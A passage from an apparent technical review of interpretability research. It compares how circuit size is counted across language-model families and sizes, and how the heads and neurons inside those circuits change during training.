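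The most inclusive count takes every head whose ratio exceeds the level expected by chance. Calculated from Xu's percentages, this count is 26 heads in Pythia-160M, 71 in Pythia-410M and 33 in Pythia-1B. It again follows the total number of heads (144, 384 and 128) rather than the number of parameters. OLMo and OLMoE have the same number of heads, but the count is 12 in OLMo and 70 in OLMoE, so the model family matters too.

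Each of these numbers counts only part of a circuit. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers, and Xu found eight or nine strong previous-token heads in all three of the billion-parameter models. Removing them also reduced accuracy on the induction test to almost zero. In Pythia-1B, the eight previous-token heads and three induction heads do not overlap, so the circuit has at least eleven heads even at the strict cut-offs.

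The removal tests call for some caution because the models were already bad at the task. Accuracy before any removal was 16 per cent in GPT-2 and between 1 and 5 per cent in the others. OLMo's 1 per cent means 20 correct answers out of 2,000. The control, which removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, sometimes had large effects. In OLMoE, removing four random heads lowered accuracy from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent. In Pythia-1B, removing one random set of heads raised it from 4 to 36 per cent, and Xu could not find out why.

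Xu also reports that 17 to 19 per cent of heads have an identifiable specialised role at every size from 124 to 410 million parameters. The method partly determines this figure, because Xu examined the top-ranked 21 per cent of heads in each model (30 of 144 or 80 of 384) and could classify most of them. The separate count against chance gives 18 per cent for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but 26 per cent for Pythia-1B and 5 per cent for OLMo.

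The number of heads found also varies between training runs of the same model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random starting points, to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. The method found between four and six heads per run, and they were mostly different from run to run. The larger models were each trained once, so a difference of one or two heads between them could easily be due to chance.

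### How many heads one must remove

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports removal counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and completing simple facts such as "The capital of France is". The fact task has two counts, one for the facts each model knew and one for the facts that all three models in the family knew.

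| Model | Heads | IOI | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Within Pythia, whether the component count rises or falls with model size depends on the task. The IOI counts of 5, 2 and 3 show no clear trend, and these models only slightly prefer the right name. The average logit difference was 0.29 in Pythia-160M, which makes the right name only 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, and 0.55 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Removing a few components may be enough to eliminate such a small preference.

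The number of induction heads rises from 22 to 28 while the total number of heads nearly triples, so their share falls. This trend is based on two models, because Venkatesh found no working induction in Pythia-160M. The test seems to have caused that result. Pythia-160M gave the right token far less probability than random guessing would, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it copies correctly 93 to 98 per cent of the time when five tokens repeat instead of one. Venkatesh also scored induction heads by where they attend, so some of the 22 or 28 may attend to the right token without contributing much.

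Counts for fact recall vary the most. Pythia-6.9B loses 80 per cent of its accuracy after the removal of 4 attention heads on its own set of facts, and 93 on the easier set shared across models. The circuit either shrinks steadily with scale or shrinks and then grows, depending on which facts are used. The count of 135 for Pythia-160M includes nearly all of the model's attention heads, so it hardly identifies a distinct circuit. It also excludes the MLP blocks, where earlier researchers found that much factual knowledge is stored.

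### Does shared attention explain the Qwen results?

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In Qwen2.5, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. If a layer has h query heads and n shared sets, each set serves

r = h / n

heads, and head i uses set number ⌊i/r⌋ (i/r rounded down). The three Qwen models have six or seven heads to a set. Venkatesh argues that the shared sets act as bottlenecks, so that a circuit concentrates in one or two places and large models with this design are easier to study than people assume. Many of today's large models share keys and values in this way, so the argument would matter if it held.

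Component counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia are hard to compare because they use different units. Removing a shared set disables every query head that uses it, so one removal in Qwen2.5 disables as many heads as six or seven removals in Pythia. The five highest-scoring IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. The formula (with r = 6) assigns all of them to set 1, so they are probably the same intervention counted five times. The other two Qwen models show the same pattern.

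A fairer comparison divides by the number of parts that one can remove separately. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 shared sets, and Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads.

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1 of 56 (1.8%) | 2 of 384 (0.5%) |
| Induction | up to 6 of 56 (10.7%) | 22 of 384 (5.7%) |
| Shared facts | 1 of 56 (1.8%) | 50 of 384 (13.0%) |

The induction figure for Qwen is an upper limit because several of the six removals may have hit the same set. By this measure, Qwen's circuit is clearly more concentrated only for facts.

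In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical set for facts is in layer 0 and is the same set as for IOI. Every later layer builds on what layer 0 writes, so removing part of it could damage the model's handling of text in general and make it fail at any task. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no harm, but this doesn't show that layer 0 matters specifically for these tasks. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the removal would help show how general the damage is. Xu did this for the 51-million-parameter model. Removing the four codeword heads from layer 0 raised the ordinary loss only from 1.71 to 1.82, while removing all 16 heads in the layer raised it to 3.96. Without the same measurement for the Qwen models, nobody knows which of these cases they resemble.

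Qwen2.5-0.5B offers cleaner evidence because its critical IOI set is in the last layer, where the effects of a removal cannot spread through later layers. Removing the set makes the model slightly prefer the wrong name. For facts, however, Venkatesh gives two counts for this model, eight removals in the text and one in the results table. The claim that fact circuits abruptly collapse into a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on which count is right.

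Even a real difference between the families might not come from the attention design. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and the fact prompts had a different format in each. Venkatesh acknowledges most of this and says that settling the question would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. Xu also found counts as low as Qwen's in two Pythia models, which have ordinary attention. Three removals cut induction accuracy by 94 per cent in Pythia-1B, and two cut it by 99 per cent in Pythia-160M. Xu measured how often the model ranked the right token first, whereas Venkatesh measured the loss, so the choice of measure may matter as much here as the architecture.

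### Edges in a copying circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues report sufficiency counts for five Pythia models. In their task, a sequence of random words includes five words followed by a target. The five words appear again later in the sequence, and the model should then produce the target. They searched for circuits with ACDC and chose a pruning threshold for each model.

They report circuit size mainly as a percentage of the graph's edges, so multiplying by the total gives the approximate number of edges in the circuit. For Pythia-410M, 4.3 per cent of 80,581 edges is about 3,465, close to the exact count of 3,444. (The graph is smaller than the one described earlier because they treat a head's three inputs as one.) The table gives their exact counts, and its last column uses the same threshold, 0.00063, for every model.

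| Model | Heads | Edges in graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Accuracy kept | Edges at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 85.0% | 590 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,396 | 96.3% | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,444 | 96.8% | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.4% | 939 | 94.1% | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,097 | 94.1% | 2,097 |

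The share of edges kept falls as the graph gets larger, but the number kept mostly rises. This count correlates much more closely with the number of heads and layers than with the number of parameters. Its rank correlation is 0.97 with graph size and 0.5 with parameter count. Pythia-1B, for example, has six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M but a smaller graph and a smaller circuit.

However, the circuits in the two largest models were less faithful than those in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They preserved less of the full model's accuracy, and their output distributions diverged more from the full model's (by about 0.5, against less than 0.3 in the smaller models). They would have to be larger to be as faithful as the smaller models' circuits.

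Using a single threshold removes part of this problem and shows more clearly that, in these four models, those with similar numbers of heads have circuits of similar size, even when their parameter counts differ. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and layers, and their circuits have 2,073 and 2,097 edges, although one model has more than three times as many parameters. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have 144 and 128 heads, and their circuits have 1,396 and 1,425 edges. ACDC's threshold does not guarantee that the circuits are equally faithful, but a cruder comparison with EAP-IG gives a similar result. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried ten circuit sizes to find the smallest EAP-IG circuit that kept about half the model's accuracy. It had roughly 2,800 edges in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and roughly 11,000 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B.

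So on this task, models with more components have larger circuits, and wider vectors alone make little difference. Having more components could also explain the growth that Tigges and colleagues found, since their larger models mostly had more heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that five models are too few to separate the effect of parameter count from those of the graph's shape, the model's skill at the task and the amount of redundancy. The match between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B is the best evidence available for separating parameter count from the graph's shape, but it is one pair of models on one task.

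The three kinds of count differ widely for these circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attend from the final position to the token that the model should copy. Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads to do 80 per cent damage on a similar task. The ACDC circuits pass through about 170 of the model's 384 heads. Many of those heads play no obvious part in copying, but ACDC includes them because it selects edges only by their effect on the predictions.

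### Models with mostly zero weights

All the models so far are dense, meaning that nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to everything it can. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

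Their circuits are much finer-grained than the others in this section. A node is a single neuron or a single channel of a vector, and an edge is one nonzero weight. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that brought the loss down to 0.15 when every node outside the set was replaced with its average activation. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

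A larger sparse model can have smaller circuits. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it got better at predicting code and its circuits shrank. The same number of weights was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer connections and didn't have to serve as many purposes. When they instead allowed more nonzero weights at the same width, the model improved but its circuits grew. Widening a dense model adds both neurons and nonzero weights, because each new neuron is fully connected, so these results don't contradict the circuit growth in Pythia. They suggest that the number of connections affects circuit size separately from the number of neurons.

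It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones.

A more basic objection is that pruning may find a circuit the model does not use. The search keeps whichever nodes make the pruned network give the right answer, but the pruned network can reach that answer in a different way from the full model. An independent replication on short English texts reproduced the size advantage on two tasks, and less clearly on a third, but it also found this problem. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about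 10 nodes. On another task, many pruning runs found circuits that failed on sentences the full model usually got right.

Circuit size in that replication also depended on how constrained the pruning was. Replacing deleted nodes with zero instead of their average usually gave much smaller circuits. Holding the model's internal rescaling of its activations at the original values gave much larger ones, because the pruned networks had been using that rescaling to amplify weak signals. So a small circuit can be a sign that the search found a shortcut.

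Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect, but they have evidence that some of their circuits are real. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly damaged performance on its task. Their account of how one model counts nested brackets correctly predicted that the full model would fail on very long lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The objection does not settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

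### Learned features in a nine-billion-parameter model

Some researchers build circuits from learned features instead of heads or neurons. They learn these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits of this kind had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

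*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on an open Google model with nine billion parameters, gives far lower feature counts. One circuit reached 95 per cent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. A circuit for subject-verb agreement had 55 features, and removing them all from the full model reduced the model's preference for the right verb to zero, so the set was both sufficient and necessary.

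The low numbers do not mean that circuits shrink in large models, because they come from a different method. The earlier method placed three autoencoders in every layer and scored each feature separately. This one uses four autoencoders in the whole model and learns which features to keep as a group. The resulting circuit shows which information the model needs at those four points, but not where the model computes it. The placement can also inflate a count. In IOI, each name has to pass through all four points and needs a feature at each, so a faithful circuit takes many features.

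Another weakness of feature counts as a measure of circuit size is that they can depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Autoencoders don't fully reconstruct a model's activations, and the earlier method put whatever they missed into a single extra node. A worse autoencoder leaves more in that node, which makes the circuit appear smaller. The Gemma circuits have no such nodes, but nobody has applied the same method to a range of model sizes, so there is no trend to report.

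### The counts side by side

| Study | Unit | Criterion | Models | Direction as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Heads and MLP blocks | Sufficient for 80% of performance | Pythia, 70M–2.8B | Up on four tasks, clearly on one |
| Xu | Heads | Shows the induction role (ratio of at least 50) | Three families, 124M–1B active | No steady trend; follows the number of heads within Pythia |
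| Venkatesh | Heads | Removal does 80% damage | Pythia, 160M–6.9B | IOI unclear, induction slightly up, facts depend on the test set |
| Venkatesh | Heads, removed in groups of six or seven | Removal does 80% damage | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–7B | IOI flat, induction up from 2 to 6, facts flat or down |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Edges | Sufficient at a chosen ACDC threshold | Pythia, 70M–1.4B | Count up with the number of heads, share down |
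| Gao and colleagues | Single weights | Sufficient for a task loss of 0.15 | Sparse models, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Down if only width grows, up if nonzero weights grow |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* | Learned features | Sufficient for a given faithfulness | One model, 9B | No comparison across sizes |

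## Following individual components through training

Several research groups have tracked individual components across training checkpoints to find out whether the heads and neurons that perform a task in the finished model also performed it earlier, which a count of the finished model's components can't show. They have mostly studied tasks that the model learns early.

During training, a circuit can shrink as components leave without being replaced, grow as components join, replace old components with new ones, or keep a component whose role changes. Jaccard similarity is a poor way to tell these cases apart, because it falls in the first three and doesn't change in the fourth.

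### A shrinking set of neurons

The best evidence that circuits shrink during training comes from subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds handle agreement. Their test sentences put a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and a model gets credit only if it prefers the right verb form after both.

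At step 512 the models favoured singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural, so accuracy was below 2 per cent. By step 2,000 the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent, and Pythia-1B reached 99.0 per cent. Over the remaining 98 per cent of training, these figures fell to 91.7 and 94.8 per cent. Pythia-1B's errors at the end of training came from sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

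To find the neurons responsible, the researchers ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position by a gradient estimate of their effect. They then tested the top k neurons together, using the agreement gap G, which is the log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when average values replace the neurons' activations. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards the partner sentence's gap when activations from that sentence replace the neurons' own.

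Nec = (G − G_average) / G

Suff = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_partner)

The same formulas apply to attention heads. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G is 3.48 and the partner's gap is −3.48. Replacing the most important head's activation with its mean reduces the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67 per cent. Replacing it with the partner's activation changes the gap to −1.25, so the head's sufficiency is 68 per cent.

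The size of the neuron set is then

k₅₀ = the smallest k for which Nec and Suff are both at least 50 per cent

Both tests interfere with the circuit and leave the rest of the model unchanged. k₅₀ is therefore closer to a removal count than to the circuit sizes of Tigges and colleagues, who corrupted everything outside the circuit. An exact search would take too long, so Yao and colleagues tested powers of two and interpolated between them.

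| k₅₀ at training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of eight runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M, range of the eight runs | 345–766 | 90–319 | 29–311 | 14–178 | 9–58 | 6–58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 (loss spike) | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 (loss spike) | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

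Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, so the set fell from 0.4 per cent of them to 0.02 per cent while accuracy barely changed. The evidence is causal because the researchers intervened on the neurons at every checkpoint. The result also holds with either of two methods of scoring neurons. In both cases, the 16 top-ranked neurons accounted for only a small part of the top 1,024's contribution at step 2,000, but for more than half at the end of training.

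However, k₅₀ counts only neurons at the subject's position, and neurons later in the sentence became more important over the same period. At the position where the model predicts the verb, the highest neuron score rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training, while the highest score at the subject rose from 0.05 to 0.40. With a 70 per cent threshold instead of 50, Pythia-1B's count rises again at the last checkpoint, probably because the finished model relies on the neurons later in the sentence. Nobody has counted the neurons in the whole circuit at each checkpoint, so the total may have shrunk less than the table suggests.

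The ten runs also show why it is hard to tell whether larger models have larger circuits. The eight runs of Pythia-410M without loss spikes ended with between 6 and 58 neurons, and Pythia-1B ended with 31. Circuit size can therefore vary nearly tenfold by chance between runs of the same model, which is enough to hide a moderate effect of model size. Tigges and colleagues found larger agreement circuits in larger models, but they had only one run of each size.

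### Nested sets and the Jaccard score

Jaccard similarity can be misleading because it doesn't distinguish a set that shrinks from one in which some members are replaced. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000. The similarity is 21/42, or 0.5, although no new neuron had joined. Two sets of 42 neurons that share 28 also score 0.5 (28/56), but a third of the neurons in the later set would be new.

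By step 50,000 the count was back to 41, and 20 of the 21 neurons were still there, giving a similarity of 20/42, or 0.48. The circuit had lost half of its neurons, then lost one more and gained 21, but a reader who saw only the two similarity scores would conclude that it had swapped many of its neurons twice. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall and rise in the count may come from the way they estimate k₅₀.

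They avoid the problem by dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set:

O(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

This gives 1.00 and 0.95 for the two comparisons. The two measures differ even more between steps 2,000 and 5,000, when the set shrank from 555 neurons to 83. The two sets share 70 neurons, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.12 but 0.84 on the second measure. The second measure can also mislead, because it equals 1 whenever one set contains the other, however much the circuit has grown or shrunk, so both sizes should be reported with it.

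A core of neurons also persisted in most of the 410M runs. In the median run, the neurons that belonged to every set after step 8,000 made up 85 per cent of the run's smallest set.

### A new head takes over

Neurons at the subject's position detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and a few late attention heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it. These heads changed far more during training than the neurons did. In Pythia-1B, layer 15, head 7 (15,7) carried most of this information at first, but by step 18,000 head (13,7) was carrying the most. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, as a percentage.

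| Head | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15,7) | 49.4 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| (15,2) | 30.7 | 24.2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| (13,7) | below 3.5 | 11.5 | 21.6 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 67.1 |

The handover was gradual, with both routes working at once for thousands of steps. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, Tigges and colleagues saw a name-mover head stop abruptly.

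Such handovers are common but hard to predict. In six of the ten 410M runs, the head that led at step 2,000 no longer led at the end, and the top three heads changed in all ten. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of the six runs, as in Pythia-1B, in a later layer in two, and in the same layer in one.

What happened to the neurons that had been feeding the old head? Yao and colleagues traced their routes with a variant of path patching. For a neuron n that acts before head h, they copied in the neuron's activation from the partner sentence and measured its sufficiency. Then they repeated the swap while holding the head's input from that position at its original value, so that the neuron couldn't act through the head. The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that passes through h:

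routed(n → h) = Suff(n) − Suff(n, with h held fixed)

They did this for the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions. Early in training, the neurons acted through head (15,7). As head (13,7) developed, the neurons in the layers before it began to act through both heads, and by the end they acted mainly through (13,7).

A neuron can switch heads in this way without changing. Both heads can read its output from the residual stream, so (13,7) may have learned to read a signal that was already there. The routing test measures only the path of the effect, so it can't distinguish a change in the neuron from a change in the head.

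The results differ in the two runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The spikes came at about step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4, and k₅₀ rose sharply at the same point in each run. Seed 3 kept its ability to make verbs agree, yet none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, ending with 255 neurons, only one of which had been in the earlier set of 35. Seed 3 is the clearest case in this research of a model replacing every measured neuron while its behaviour held steady, but a disruption of training caused the replacement.

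### Turnover among induction heads

The set of heads that act as induction heads changes during training even without a loss spike. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) applied the attention test from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* to up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. With the strict cut-off (a ratio of at least 50), the number of induction heads reached its final level of three to six within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed flat or fell slightly. However, the first set of heads to pass the test overlapped only partly with the final set, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE.

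These three similar scores come from different histories. The table gives the membership changes that Xu's figures imply.

| Model | First set | Final set | In both | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

OLMo kept its first head and gained two others, so its similarity of 0.33 reflects growth alone. The other two models replaced heads, including some very strong ones. In OLMoE, the top two heads at the start had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1. The similarity stays between 0.2 and 0.5 for any cut-off from 30 to 100, so heads close to the cut-off don't explain the result.

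These sets are so small that adding or removing one head changes the score considerably, and each model was trained only once. Xu therefore treats the turnover as the finding and expects the particular heads to differ from run to run.

Pythia-1B's accuracy on this test also changed during training. Early on, removing the three heads that the model later lost lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so accuracy must then have been above 10 per cent. By the end of training it was 4 to 5 per cent. The model could still copy repeated sequences, but it got worse at this version of the task, which has a single repeated token, and the change of heads may be part of the reason.

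### Neurons in a code model never settle

The most detailed record of components being replaced comes from Wilam (2026), *Representational drift in a code model*, which examined 35 checkpoints of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", the paper lists the 5 per cent of MLP neurons that respond most to it, compared with the same word outside its grammatical role. Each element has 7,373 of these "carriers" at every checkpoint, so the set can change only when some neurons replace others.

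Wilam built every list of carriers twice, from two batches of prompts, to separate real change from noise. At a trained checkpoint, the two lists share 84 per cent of their carriers, so a difference between checkpoints counts as real change only if more than 16 per cent of the carriers differ.

Wilam could measure the loss for 16 elements whose grammar determines or narrows down the next token. For most of these, the loss had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through training. Dependence on the current carriers kept rising. At the first checkpoint, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The set of carriers never settled for any of the 169 elements. Late in training, 30 per cent of the carriers still changed over 20,000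 to 30,000 steps, not counting changes due to noise.

Wilam tested whether the method could have missed a settling point by adding artificial settling points to the data. The method detected 99 per cent of the abrupt ones, but none of the gradual ones that began at a trillion tokens or later. Some sets may therefore have been starting to settle when the record ended.

At the end of training, 14 per cent of the neurons listed at 84 billion tokens were still on the list. Removing the old list from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.42), so its effect was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Removing the final list did significantly more damage. The function had largely moved to other neurons, at least for the elements where Wilam could test it.

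Neurons that leave a list often come back. Of 18 million departures, 57 per cent ended in a return to the same list, compared with 17 per cent for similar neurons that were off it at the same time. Yet the list as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of suitable neurons, of which the model uses a changing sample.

This could still be consistent with the stable core that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia, because the two sets of neurons are very different. Yao and colleagues chose a few dozen neurons for their effect on one grammatical decision, whereas Wilam chose thousands for how strongly they respond. A small core could stay in place among thousands of changing neurons. Wilam also checked narrower lists, which changed at nearly the same rate, but even the narrowest, the top 1 per cent, contains about 1,500 neurons. Ranking the code model's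 neurons by causal effect would show whether it also has a stable core.

### Heads that retire and heads that change jobs

A head that no longer looks like an induction head may still be useful for induction. Xu tested this by removing the heads that had lost the induction pattern and comparing the damage to the effect of removing random heads in the same layers.

In Pythia-1B, all three lost heads became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Removing them at the end of training changed accuracy by +0.3 points, no more than removing random heads did, so they no longer contributed to the task. One lost head in OLMoE, (10,2), also became a sink, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

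OLMoE's two strongest early heads instead turned into duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence. Removing one of them, (6,1), from the finished model lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from only about 5 per cent. That drop was 5.5 standard deviations worse than the average for random heads. Removing a third duplicate-token head, (3,15), which had not shown the induction pattern at any checkpoint, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The model therefore depends on duplicate-token heads for this task, and (6,1) changed its role but stayed in the circuit, although a count based on the induction pattern would record it as having left.

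Xu concludes that these heads carry out the step of induction that finds the earlier occurrence. Removing them shows that the model needs them, but not what it uses them for. In the usual account, an induction head uses a previous-token head to find the right place and needs no duplicate-token head. If OLMoE came to rely more on duplicate-token heads during training, the way it does induction may have changed along with the roles of the heads. Only this model, trained once, showed the switch.

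In all three models, no head that became a sink later stopped being one, so the change appears to be permanent. The number of sink heads grew in each model (from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1B, for example). Some of the turnover in induction heads may therefore come from heads permanently becoming sinks, which play no part in the task.

### Growing sets of heads

Whether Pythia-1B's induction circuit grew depends on the cut-off for counting a head. The strict count did not rise once the circuit had formed. Xu's most inclusive count, of every head above the chance level, rose from 20 at step 1,000 to 33 at step 5,000 and 43 at step 80,000, but was 33 at the end. Most of these heads attend only weakly to the right token, and Xu did not remove the additional ones to test whether the model uses them. The attention pattern appeared in more heads, but that may not mean the circuit grew.

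The largest reported growth is in circuits for factual recall. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B between 20 and 838 billion tokens, plus the finished model at 2.7 trillion. Their prompts covered 160 facts of ten types, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. For each predicted token, they traced back through the network and kept every head or MLP block whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11 to 41 per cent of the model's 1,024 heads.

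They sorted the heads by how widely each contributes.

| Type of head | Contributes to | First checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-specific | Answers to one type of question | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | Answers to individual facts | 11 | 99 |

(A few heads fall into a fourth type, which contributes to the names of subjects and answers.)

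The model was still learning during part of this growth, so a larger circuit may simply reflect more knowledge. Accuracy on places first reached 80 per cent at step 25,000, and accuracy on people's names at step 70,000. The heads also kept switching type, and the answer-specific heads changed most. The set of answer-specific heads at the last intermediate checkpoint and the set in the finished model had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2.

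That figure is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. The two checkpoints are 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than two-thirds of training. Also, a head counts as answer-specific if it passes the threshold for at least one fact but for no more than a tenth of the facts of any type. Each type has between 12 and 20 facts, so for one-token answers the limit is one or two facts per type. A small change in a head's contribution to a single fact can therefore move the head into or out of the category.

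Hakimi and colleagues removed no heads, so it is unclear how many of the 423 are necessary. Their types also describe where in a sentence a head contributes, not what it does there. An answer-specific head that starts contributing to more tokens becomes general, even if it treats the answer exactly as before. These changes of type are therefore not changes of role like that of OLMoE's head (6,1).

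The 32 MLP blocks mostly stayed in the general category. But Hakimi and colleagues note that a block can look general because it groups thousands of neurons together. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), a finer-grained study of the same model, found far more change. According to Wilam, the top 1 per cent of neurons for a set of 906 facts overlapped by at most 10.2 per cent between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart, so the most important neurons in a block can change even when the block's category does not.

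### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

All of this concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers usually follow it with mid-training on more selective data and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) tracks OLMo-3-7B through all three stages on arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems.

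The study measures each head's importance by activation patching, using two scores. The greedy score reflects whether patching the head restores the model's top answer, and the distributional score reflects how much it changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The two scores agree for most components, but "ghost heads" have a high greedy score and almost no effect on the probabilities. This can happen when two answers are nearly tied, because a tiny change in their probabilities can then change which one ranks first.

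Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed, and they became rarer within each stage. A circuit selected by the greedy score alone could therefore seem to grow at the start of a stage and then shrink, even if what the heads do barely changed. Mid-training also concentrated the effects in a few heads on which both scores agreed, which shrinks the circuit whichever score is used.

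Reinforcement learning made the model's first answer more reliable, but it did not raise the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Two further tests indicated that the improvement came from a slight shift across the whole model, with no reorganisation of individual circuits. This suggests that a circuit found before reinforcement learning may still apply afterwards, though the result covers only mathematics in one model.

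### A mechanism that did change

In one case, researchers have shown that the mechanism itself changed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the first few thousand steps of IOI learning, before the period in which Tigges and colleagues found a stable algorithm. Early on, Pythia models do worse than chance, preferring "John" to "Mary" in the standard example. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M preferred the right name in only 32 per cent of cases, with an average logit difference of −0.75. Nine further runs of the same model all showed this dip. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during this time.

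Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to heads that copy the repeated name: 21 of 144 in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia-410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia-1B. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference in all three models. To check that the heads copy names, they changed only the heads' input at the first mention of the repeated name, and the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

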